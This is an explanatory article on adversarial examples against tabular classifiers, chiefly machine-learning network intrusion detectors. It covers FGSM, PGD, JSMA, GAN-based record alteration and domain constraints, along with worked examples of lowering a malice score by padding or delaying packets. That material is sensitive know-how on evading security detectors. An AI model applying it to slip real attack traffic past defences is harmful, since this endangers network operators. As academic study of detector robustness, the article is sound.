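# Adversarial examples on tabular data: do attacks from images and text work on network traffic features?

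## Flow records, the classifiers that read them, and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Later work found similar weaknesses in models that process text. Tabular data, a further case, consists of records with a fixed set of named features, often of mixed types such as continuous measurements, whole-number counts and categories.

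Many security tools receive network traffic as flow records, table rows that each summarise a conversation between two computers. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) labels traffic as benign or malicious, and the systems discussed here do so with a trained classifier. An attacker who could alter a malicious flow just enough to get a benign label would evade detection. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) asked whether attacks designed for images, where the attacker can set every pixel at will, still work when the domain limits which features an attacker can change and how.

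Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether these attacks work on network traffic features. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It labelled 99.98% of test flows correctly. When they moved each feature by at most a hundredth of its standard deviation, in directions computed on a neural network, the forest's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked a random forest trained on another dataset, using nominally larger changes and a wider range of attacks. That forest still flagged 99.7% of the attack flows in the worst case.

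The two experiments differ in their features as well as their data. Zaro let the attack change 42 of 82 features, while Raj and colleagues perturbed all 30 of theirs, including the flow's identifier and timestamp. Zaro removed those columns because they can leak the label. A forest that relies on them might be easy to mislead with a change that means nothing on a network, though that explanation is untested.

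### From packets to a flow record

*A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026) defines a flow as the sequence of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol number. A bidirectional flow groups both directions of the conversation. An extraction program then replaces each flow's packets with statistics about them. Researchers usually use CICFlowMeter, an open-source tool from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, whose roughly 80 features Wu and colleagues call the de facto standard.

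The first packet in a flow determines which direction counts as forward, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025). TCP sets up a connection before sending data, and a TCP flow runs from the SYN packet that opens the connection to the FIN packet that closes it. UDP has no such packets, so the feature extraction tool uses elapsed time to decide where a flow ends. By default, it cuts off both TCP and UDP flows after 600 seconds, according to *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025).

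Consider a client that sends a server 10 UDP packets containing 1,000 bytes in all. The last packet leaves 2 seconds after the first, and the server never answers. A simplified record of that flow looks like this:

| Feature | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | UDP | packet header |
| Duration | 2 s | last timestamp minus first |
| Forward packets | 10 | count |
| Forward bytes | 1,000 | sum |
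| Backward packets | 0 | count |
| Mean packet size | 100 bytes | 1,000 / 10 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 10 / 2 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 1,000 / 2 |
| Mean gap between packets | 0.22 s | 2 / 9 |

The last four entries are calculated from the ones above them. Zaro checked eight identities of this kind in CICFlowMeter's output, including the one for bytes per second, and they held for every unaltered test flow. A flow with a single packet lasts zero seconds, so its rate is undefined. Raj and colleagues drop rows with infinite values, while Wu and colleagues write a zero instead.

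Extraction also loses information. Ten packets of 100 bytes give the same entries as five packets of 50 bytes and five of 150, if the timing is the same. A full record would differ only in its columns for the smallest, largest and spread of packet sizes. Nobody can therefore recover the original packets from a row, and a row that a program has edited directly may not correspond to any possible packets. Researchers call the space of number vectors the feature space, and the space of real objects behind them, here network packets, the problem space.

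### What the classifier does with a row

The detector's code usually rescales the row first, because a column with values in the hundreds would otherwise outweigh a column of fractions. Raj and colleagues, for instance, subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The model then turns the row into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Zaro sets the threshold so that about 1% of benign flows cause a false alarm. An attacker wants a malicious flow to get a score that doesn't raise an alarm.

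According to Zaro, tree ensembles are the strongest and most widely used classifiers for flow features. A decision tree sends a row through a series of threshold tests (for example, bytes per second above 450, then mean packet size below 120) until the row reaches a leaf with a label. A random forest trains many such trees on random samples of the data and takes a vote. Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost is a common implementation, add trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

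Neural networks are the main alternative. They pass the scaled row through layers of weighted sums, and their output mostly varies gradually as a feature changes. A tree ensemble's output stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them. In the example above, a drop from 500 to 451 bytes per second changes nothing at the first test, but a drop to 449 sends the row down a different branch. Trees therefore lack the slope in the model's error that standard image attacks follow.

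Some detectors don't need labelled attacks for training. Wu and colleagues use an isolation forest, which repeatedly cuts the data at random values of random features. It treats rows that end up alone after only a few cuts as anomalies.

Zaro's supervised classifiers, two tree ensembles and two neural networks, each detected at least 99.9% of attack flows from families they had trained on. Zaro treats these figures as upper bounds because near-identical flows from one attack session can fall into both the training and the test data.

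Four public datasets recur in experiments on such classifiers, and critics have found faults in several of them:

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the KDD Cup 1999 data, with 41 features per connection drawn from a simulated military network of 1998.
- UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales in 2015, mixes normal traffic with generated attacks of nine kinds.
- CTU-13 contains thirteen captures of botnet traffic, mixed with normal and background traffic, from the Czech Technical University in 2011.
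- CIC-IDS2017 covers five days of staged traffic, including denial-of-service attacks, port scans and password guessing, which its creators converted to flow records with CICFlowMeter.

### Adversarial examples on images

Szegedy and colleagues started with an image x that a network classified correctly. They searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r a wrong label of their choice, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. For every image they tried, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They treat the network's new label as an error because they explicitly assume that imperceptibly small changes to an image do not normally change what it shows. The correct label, both before and after the change, is the one a person gives when looking at the image.

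*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for adversarial examples that also led to an attack requiring much less computation. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit give a shift of 3.9, while the 42 features that Zaro leaves open to the attacker give 0.2. A model with few inputs can put more weight on each, so the comparison only hints that an attacker may be able to shift the sum less on a table than on an image.

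Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is for input x with correct label y, and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each value in x increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. In their best-known example, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the model labelled the altered picture of a panda a gibbon.

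A single long step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

If a step leaves the permitted region around the original x, the projection Π moves the result back into it. When no input may change by more than ε, projecting means clipping each one to the range from x − ε to x + ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

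*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) reports a small teaching experiment that shows the effect of the extra steps. Before the attacks, the network recognised 98.63% of handwritten digits. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.15, FGSM cut accuracy to 60.20% and PGD with 20 steps cut it to 32.47%.

### Measuring the size of a change

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance it applies to. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

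- L0 counts how many inputs differ between x and x′.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one input, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

They add that none of these perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. The approximation has still been good enough for research on adversarial images to rely on it.

These distances work less well on a flow record. Suppose the client in the example spreads its 10 packets over 4 seconds instead of 2. Duration doubles, the rates fall to 2.5 packets and 250 bytes per second, and the mean gap rises to 0.44 seconds. Among the features in the table, the L0 distance is 4. The L2 and L∞ distances are both about 250, almost entirely because the bytes-per-second column has large values. If the extractor reported kilobytes per second instead, both distances would be about 3 or less.

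Rescaling removes the dependence on units, but ε remains hard to interpret. Zaro takes logarithms before standardising and converts the budgets back into changes in raw feature values. At ε = 0.05 an attacker can multiply a typical modifiable feature by about 1.18, at 0.2 by about 1.9, and at 0.5 by about 5. A budget of 0.2 could raise the example's 500 bytes per second to about 950. The same ε allows a quite different change under another scaling, so two studies that report results at ε = 0.1 may have tested attackers of very different strength.

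### What the attacker knows, and what "transfer" means

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, so they belong to the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, also distinguishes a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the training data but not the parameters.

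A black-box attacker can work by trial and error. One of Zaro's attacks goes through the modifiable features in random order, tries a step up and a step down on each, and keeps whichever change lowers the detector's score. This requires no gradient, so it also works on tree ensembles. But it does require the score, which a NIDS on someone else's network is unlikely to reveal. An attacker who sees only the final label has less information to guide the search.

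The other route is to train a surrogate model. In the usual procedure, as Sheatsley and colleagues describe it, the attacker collects the victim model's labels for a set of inputs, trains the surrogate on them, runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the results to the victim. The attacker hopes the adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made for one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer between digit classifiers. Depending on the pair of models, the second misclassified from 2% to 87% of the examples made for the first.

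Authors also use "transfer" to mean that a technique invented for images is useful on tables. "Carry over" is less ambiguous for that meaning. The distinction matters in practice because PGD could carry over well to neural networks that classify flows, while the examples it produces fail to transfer to the random forest that a company runs.

### Text as an intermediate case

Some of the difficulties of attacking tabular data appeared earlier in attacks on text classifiers. Gradient methods can make a pixel slightly brighter, but they cannot change a letter slightly because letters are discrete.

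Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients all the same. Their model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing character a with character b means moving the 1 from one slot to the other, and the gradient gives an estimate of what that would do to the loss:

estimated gain = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One gradient computation scores every possible swap at every position. The attack applies the most promising swaps, then repeats on the altered text. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The attack uses the gradient only to find candidate swaps, because the gradient's estimate holds for tiny changes and a swap is a large one. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, using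 the gradient to shortlist 50 candidate tokens for each position.

Searching for edits that fool the model does matter. Hummel and colleagues also gave a spam filter messages with preset misspellings, odd spacing and a friendly closing phrase, and the filter accepted none of the displayed messages as legitimate. We can infer little from this about a determined attacker, who would choose the edits by watching how the model responds.

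The harder problem is deciding whether an altered text still means the same thing. Character edits are fairly safe. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify the altered news stories, median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Word swaps are riskier. If "a good movie" becomes "a bad movie", the classifier should change its answer. The team therefore allowed only near-synonyms with the same part of speech and did not change common function words. Under those rules, one or two swaps produced adversarial examples for just 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly.

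Papers on other attacks reported far higher success rates under looser rules. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had people rate the output of two well-known synonym attacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant agreement that the meaning had survived, the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. When the team tightened one attack's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the models' apparent weakness had come from edits that a careful reader would not accept. In a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed texts from nine attacks and recognised 60.3% of the adversarial ones as computer-altered.

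### Meaning in a table

Ordinary people cannot make that judgement about a flow record. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that image attacks try to hide distortion from human sight, which makes no sense for data that people do not perceive. Distance alone cannot replace human judgement either. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, so the L0 distance is 1, but the applicant is now a different risk and a rejection would be correct.

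An adversarial example for network traffic should be judged by whether real traffic could have produced the row and whether that traffic would still carry out the attack. A row can fail the first test by breaking a domain constraint, a rule that every genuine record obeys, such as the absence of TCP flags on a UDP flow. FGSM does not enforce these rules. If packet counts in the training data have a standard deviation of 30, a step of ε = 0.05 turns the example's 10 packets into 11.5 or 8.5. It also changes bytes per second without keeping it consistent with the flow's byte count and duration.

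The result of the second test depends on the attack. A port scanner who isn't in a hurry loses very little by spreading 10 packets over 4 seconds. But a flood that works by overwhelming its target becomes less effective as it slows down, even if every number in the resulting record is correct.

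## What theory says about perturbing a constrained record

An image attack must keep the altered picture within a distance ε of the original. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, add a second limit for tabular data, which is that the altered row must also obey the domain constraints. For a row x, the attacker's problem is then:

find δ such that the model mislabels x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω

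The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per feature. ‖δ‖ₚ is its size under a distance such as L2 or L∞, Ω is the set of constraints, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, drop the fixed budget and ask for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y · f(x + δ) < 0

Each component of g(x + δ) ≤ b is one constraint. The label y is +1 or −1 and the model's label is the sign of f, so the model is wrong when the product of y and f is negative. The solution gives the distance from the record to the nearest valid record that the model misclassifies. An attacker with budget ε can succeed exactly when that distance is at most ε.

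A new constraint can only remove candidates from this search, so the distance stays the same or grows. A constraint therefore cannot help an attacker who searches perfectly.

### Four types of constraint

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, reviewed the rules that earlier attacks had to obey and designed a small formal language for them. It covers four types of constraint:

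| Type | What it limits | Example in a flow record |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | which features the attacker can change | the destination port, if the target service listens on only one |
| Bounds | how low or high a value can go | no packet larger than 1,500 bytes |
| Type | what kind of value a feature takes | a whole number of packets; a protocol from a fixed list |
| Relation | how features depend on each other | total bytes = packets × mean packet size |

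In this language, a rule compares two expressions built from features, constants and the four arithmetic operations. Longer rules join these comparisons with "and" or "or". An expression can also refer to the record's original values, so the rule that an attacker can add packets but not remove them becomes "forward packets ≥ original forward packets". The ban on TCP flags in UDP flows becomes "protocol is not UDP, or flag count = 0".

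Researchers write such rules from knowledge of the protocols or learn them from data, and the lists can be long. For a version of the CTU-13 botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues identified 324 immutable features and 360 relations, 34 of them non-linear.

Each type of constraint restricts an attacker differently. An immutable feature removes one direction of movement. A bound has no effect until the attacker reaches it, so a 100-byte packet can grow by 1,400 bytes before it hits the limit in the table. Whole-number features can change only in whole steps. If the budget allows a change of 1.5 packets, a flow of 10 packets can have 9, 10 or 11, and a budget below one packet allows no change. A rule with "or" can split the valid records into separate regions, so that an attack that moves in small steps never gets from one to another.

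Relations matter most for flow records, because so many of the columns are calculated from others.

### Padding ten packets

Suppose a linear detector computes a malice score for the client that sends 10 UDP packets, containing 1,000 bytes in all, over 2 seconds. Three of the detector's features have the weights below. An attack that treats the features as independent raises mean packet size from 100 to 120 bytes because that feature has a negative weight.

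| Feature | Weight | Original | Mean size changed alone | Every packet padded by 20 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size (bytes) | −0.03 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Total bytes | +0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Bytes per second | +0.004 | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| Change in score | | | −0.6 | 0 |

Raising only the mean packet size from 100 to 120 bytes lowers the score by 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, but the resulting row is impossible because ten packets with a mean of 120 bytes contain 1,200 bytes, and the row still lists 1,000. The client can reach a mean of 120 by padding every packet with 20 bytes. Total bytes then rise by 200 and the byte rate by 100, which adds 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 to the score and cancels the reduction.

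Other consistent changes do lower the score. If the client sends the same packets over 4 seconds, the byte rate falls by 250 and the score by 1.0, more than with the impossible change. If it also pads the packets, the byte rate is 1,200 / 4 = 300 and the score falls by 1.2. A tester who tried only padding would wrongly conclude that the rules protect this detector.

The result also depends on the model. The earlier decision tree tests whether bytes per second are above 450 and then whether mean packet size is below 120. The original row passes both tests, but the padded row passes only the first, so it ends at a different leaf even though the linear score did not change.

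### How much of an attack survives

For linear rules and a linear score, the loss to the attacker has an exact formula. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, studied sensor readings from power grids and water systems, where physical laws link the measurements. If one wire splits into two, for example, the current in the first must equal the sum of the other two. They write such rules as a matrix equation A · x = c and prove that an altered reading still satisfies it exactly when

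A · δ = 0

The perturbations that meet this condition form the null space of A. Any sum or multiple of permitted perturbations is also permitted, so an attacker can build a large valid change out of small ones.

Now let the score be w · x, with one weight per feature, and let the attacker have an L2 budget of ε. Split w into a part that lies in the null space, Pw, and a part at right angles to it. A permitted δ has no component along the second part, so w · δ = Pw · δ. That product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Pw and uses the whole budget, which gives

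largest change in score = ε · ‖Pw‖

If no rule in A repeats another, P = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. Without any rules, the largest change would be ε · ‖w‖.

Suppose a linear score has two features with weights w = (3, 4), and the perturbation can have length at most ε = 1. An unconstrained attacker can change the score by up to √(3² + 4²) = 5. If both features must move equally, the attacker can only move along (1, 1)/√2, and the largest change is (3 + 4)/√2 = 4.95. If they must move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the largest change is (4 − 3)/√2 = 0.71. Each rule removes one of the two dimensions, but the first reduces the largest change by 1% and the second by 86%. Counting constraints is therefore a poor way to judge how much protection they give.

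Padding is the extreme case because it permits only one direction of change. With the packet count and duration fixed, each extra byte of mean size adds 10 to total bytes and 5 to the byte rate, so the direction is (1, 10, 5). The weighted sum along it is −0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0, so the weights have no component in that direction. If the client can also change the duration, it has a second direction.

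The relation between rate, bytes and duration involves a division, so the formula only approximates it for small changes. Taking logarithms can make such relations linear. For example, total bytes = packets × mean size becomes log(bytes) = log(packets) + log(mean size). But rules that were already sums, such as total packets = forward packets + backward packets, become nonlinear on a log scale.

For a smooth non-linear model, the gradient takes the place of w over short distances. Li and colleagues give an example with the loss 2x² + 2y², the rule 2x + y = 2 and a starting point of (0.4, 1.2), where the gradient is (1.6, 4.8). The loss rises at a rate of 5.06 per unit of distance in the steepest direction and 3.58 along the line that the rule permits, so an attacker who follows the rule can still raise the loss, but more slowly.

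A result about random restrictions gives a rough idea of how much larger a constrained attacker's perturbation typically has to be. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) restrict the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier, they prove that with high probability the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as large as it would be without the restriction. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times as large. In high-dimensional data such as images, that may still be too small to notice. They extend the result to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, curves only slightly.

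By this rule, Zaro's attacker, who could change 42 of 82 features, would need perturbations only about √(82/42) = 1.4 times as large as an unconstrained attacker's. This estimate is loose because the guarantee is tight only for subspaces of a few hundred dimensions, and the columns an attacker controls are not a random selection. In the example with weights (3, 4), the rule predicts that about 3.5 of the 5 remains, while the actual figures were 4.95 and 0.71.

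Neither result covers tree ensembles, which have no gradient to project. Their decision boundaries also have corners, whereas Fawzi and colleagues assume a smooth boundary. For a random forest, theory shows only that constraints cannot help the attacker.

### From a row back to packets

These calculations treat an attack as an edit to a row, but a real attacker has to send packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) relates the two through a feature mapping φ, which turns a real object z into a feature vector, as an extraction program turns a flow's packets into a record. In most security settings, as with flow records, φ has no inverse.

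An attacker therefore applies a sequence of transformations T to the object, and the classifier receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

Here δ* is the perturbation that an attack on the row would have produced. The remainder, η, consists of side-effect features, which change because the object must still work. In the padding example, δ* was the 20-byte increase in mean size, and η was the increase in total bytes and byte rate.

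Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hinder the attacker. An attacker can predict the side effects of padding with simple arithmetic, but others are harder to foresee. If a client sends extra packets to alter its timing statistics, the server may answer some of them, which changes the columns for backward traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that, when features differ greatly from the objects behind them, an attacker generally cannot compute the exact effect of η in advance.

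They also list four requirements that a real transformation has to meet. Their examples come mostly from software, but the requirements also apply to traffic:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. A client can delay or pad its own packets, but it cannot withdraw a reply that the server has already sent.
- **Preserved semantics.** The object must still do its job, which an attacker can check with automated tests. A port scan still has to find out which ports are open.
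- **Plausibility.** The object should look ordinary to a person who inspects it. An analyst might notice packets that contain nothing but zeros.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any processing that comes before the classifier. A gateway that strips padding would undo the change in the example.

Two theorems connect attacks on rows with attacks on objects. The first states that an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on the row exists under the constraints Ω. Negative results on feature vectors are therefore valuable, because if no valid row fools the detector, no packets will either. However, an experiment usually shows only that particular searches failed, not that no adversarial row exists. The constraints must also be no stricter than reality. For example, Zaro's negative result for a random forest is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker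 who can influence one of the 40 columns that Zaro held fixed.

By the second theorem, an attack on the object exists if an attack on the row exists and, for every permitted perturbation, the attacker has a transformation that produces exactly that perturbation and meets all four requirements. The condition on transformations holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately. It rarely holds for flow records, so a successful attack on rows shows only that an attack with packets might be possible.

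### What counts as a small change

Human perception cannot define a small change to a table, so researchers need another measure. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. The answer may not matter, since a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector has succeeded however visible the change was.

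One alternative is the L0 distance, which counts the features that change. It works for mixed data types and needs no common unit. But it treats all features alike, and Kireev and colleagues object that features differ too much for that. In a flow record, padding changes at least three columns and may take an attacker very little effort, while a different destination port changes only one column but may send the attack to a service that isn't there.

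They propose to limit the attacker's cost instead:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The cost can be in dollars, and it doesn't have to be symmetric. For a sender near the capacity of its link, for instance, slowing down is easy and speeding up is not. They then subtract the cost from the gain g, what the attacker earns from a successful attack, to get the utility:

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the alteration leaves the gain unchanged, each record has its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. With a margin of $50, a fraudster could spend up to $150 disguising a $200 payment and up to $1,950 disguising a $2,000 one. A single ε for the whole dataset would miss that difference. On a public dataset of about 600,000 transactions, attacks on a neural network called TabNet brought an average profit of $125 per adversarial example, at prices the team had estimated.

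Three of their simplifications fit network traffic badly. They add up a separate cost for each feature, so padding would be counted three times even though it is one action. For traffic, it would make more sense to assign the cost to the action, such as each extra byte or second. They also chose features that don't depend on each other, which would exclude many of the columns in a flow record. Finally, they assume that altering a record leaves the gain unchanged, which is untrue of a flood that has to slow down. They report that dropping this assumption made no significant difference on their data, which did not include network traffic.

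In their 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues defend the use of distance, noting that staff check some automated decisions by hand, so an obviously odd record could still fail. They chose the L2 distance because it is the best established, and they observe that nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with human judgement. Kireev and colleagues' answer to manual checks is to reduce the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being caught. That requires estimating how likely an analyst is to notice, which is hard.

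Distance can be a misleading measure of robustness, as an experiment on Android malware shows. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a linear classifier and a hardened version of it, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured that the inserted code never ran. They evaded both classifiers every time, not counting apps on which their software tool crashed. The hardened classifier forced them to add more features, but general statistics about the altered apps hardly differed between the two classifiers, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The hardened classifier was more robust when judged by distance, but it gave little extra protection against this attacker.

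Sometimes an attacker even wants a large change. In the power-grid attacks that Li and colleagues studied, the attacker tries to feed false measurements to the operator, and a tiny error would achieve nothing. The researchers therefore report the L2 norm of the injected error to measure the attack's strength.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, judge the size of a change relative to the flow's own behaviour. They study detectors that divide traffic into fixed time windows and compute statistics for each one. Their attacker shifts packets in time just enough to move some of them into a neighbouring window, and keeps the shifts within the flow's usual variation in timing.

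In the running example, the first five packets fall in the first one-second window, with the fifth arriving at 0.89 seconds. Delaying that packet by 0.12 seconds moves it into the second window, so the first window's packet count drops from 5 to 4 and its bytes from 500 to 400. Both features fall by 20%, though the delay is unremarkable if the gaps between packets normally vary by more than 0.12 seconds. A distance between rows would measure the 20% changes but not how little the attacker altered the traffic to produce them.

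### Valid records and working attacks

A small change to a record can satisfy every rule of the data's structure and still stop the attack from working. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) therefore separates two levels of constraint. A record is valid if it meets the domain constraints, which come from the structure of the data, such as the rules of the communication protocols. It is coherent with its class if it also meets the class-specific constraints, which describe a particular kind of attack.

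Slowloris, for example, is a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by keeping many connections open and sending requests extremely slowly. An altered record in which each connection closes after a tenth of a second could be valid, and the detector might well label it benign, but connections that short would not tie up the server. Vitorino's master's thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), concludes that a successful adversarial attack is not guaranteed to be a successful cyber-attack.

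Coherence is hard to turn into rules. Vitorino and colleagues' method records the ranges and combinations of values that occur in each class of the data, and uses them to choose its changes. In practice, a record counts as coherent if it resembles earlier attacks of the same kind. This can be too strict, because a scan slower than any in the dataset may still find every open port, or too lenient, because an attack may fail even if each of its features is within the usual range.

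Kireev and colleagues treat any feasible record that achieves the attacker's goal within budget as a threat, whether or not it keeps its original meaning. This is the better standard for testing a detector, since attackers have no reason to imitate earlier attacks. But it is harder to apply, because a row of statistics doesn't show whether the attacker achieved the goal.

Real packets always produce a row that satisfies the true constraints, but a row that is valid under a given list of rules may not be realisable, meaning that no actual traffic could produce it. Suppose the rules require that total bytes equal packets × mean size, and that the mean lie between the smallest and largest packet sizes. A row with 10 packets, 1,000 bytes, a mean of 100, a smallest packet of 100 and a largest of 200 satisfies both rules. But if the mean is 100 bytes and no packet is smaller than that, every packet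 must be exactly 100 bytes, so none can be 200.

A further rule would catch this case, but similar cases could exist in other combinations of columns. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that published attacks enforce different types of constraint and produce examples that range from loosely to totally realistic. Two studies can therefore both report success rates for "valid" adversarial examples while using quite different definitions of "valid".

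## Image attacks run on flow features, with and without validity rules

The first attacks on flow records applied few validity rules or none. In *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, Rigaki (2017) ran attacks from image research on several common classifiers without knowing the classifiers' internals. Changing 6.25% of the input lowered detection accuracy by 5% to 28%. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) later listed this thesis among works that ignored domain constraints, in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*.

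Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) reported in *IDSGAN* that altered attack records evaded almost all detection. They altered the records with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn in competition. The generator takes an attack record and nine random numbers and outputs an altered record. The discriminator learns to imitate the labels that the target detector gives to altered and normal records. The generator then uses the discriminator's gradient to learn to produce records that look benign. The attacker needs nothing from the detector except its labels, so the method also works on tree ensembles. On denial-of-service records from NSL-KDD, seven types of classifier detected between 73% and 85% of the original attacks, but none detected more than 1.6% of the altered ones.

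Lin and colleagues tried to preserve the attacks. NSL-KDD's features fall into four groups: intrinsic properties of the connection, the content of its payload, statistics on connections in the past two seconds, and statistics on the past 100 connections. For denial of service, they held the intrinsic and two-second features fixed because these represent how the attack works. The generator could set the remaining features to any value within their range.

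That freedom allows impossible records. Suppose a flood has opened 300 connections to one server in the past two seconds, and all of them failed with the same error. The past 100 connections all fall within those two seconds, so the server's error rate must be 100% whether it is measured over the past two seconds or the past 100 connections. The generator has to leave the two-second rate at 100%, but it can lower the 100-connection rate to zero.

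The drop in detection also depended on how many features the generator could change. When the team held 12 more features constant, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record by its most similar training records, detected 71% of the altered attacks instead of 1%. The neural network detected 48% and the random forest 26%, while a naive Bayes classifier still detected less than 1%.

### A saliency attack that follows protocol rules

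In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether constraints protect a detector. They trained neural networks on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 and, for comparison, on images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs.

They adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an image attack that changes few inputs. FGSM and PGD move every input a little, whereas JSMA picks the most influential input, changes it, and repeats until the label flips or the attack has used up its allowance of inputs. The attack needs to know how each class score responds to each input. If fₜ is the score of the target class, here "benign", input i is a candidate when

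(∂fₜ/∂xᵢ) · (Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ) < 0

A change to the input must push the benign score and the sum of the other scores in opposite directions. In the original attack, a setting determined whether all changes raised inputs or all lowered them. The adapted version uses the better direction for each input.

The team learned its protocol rules from the training data. They treated the transport protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) as a primary feature, which means its value limits the values other features can take. They allowed a feature with a protocol if at least one training record contained both. After they turned each category into its own input, NSL-KDD had 123 inputs, of which 112 were allowed with TCP, 29 with ICMP and 27 with UDP.

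The attack applies these rules at every step. In the team's example, it starts from a UDP flow that uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and changing the service to FTP would help the attack most. Because FTP occurs only with TCP in the data, the attack also changes the protocol to TCP and sets every input that TCP does not allow to zero.

On both traffic datasets, more than 95% of the attacks succeeded, about the same rate as on the images. In one NSL-KDD run, adversarial examples differed from the originals in about 4 of the 123 inputs on average. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the constraints they studied gave no protection.

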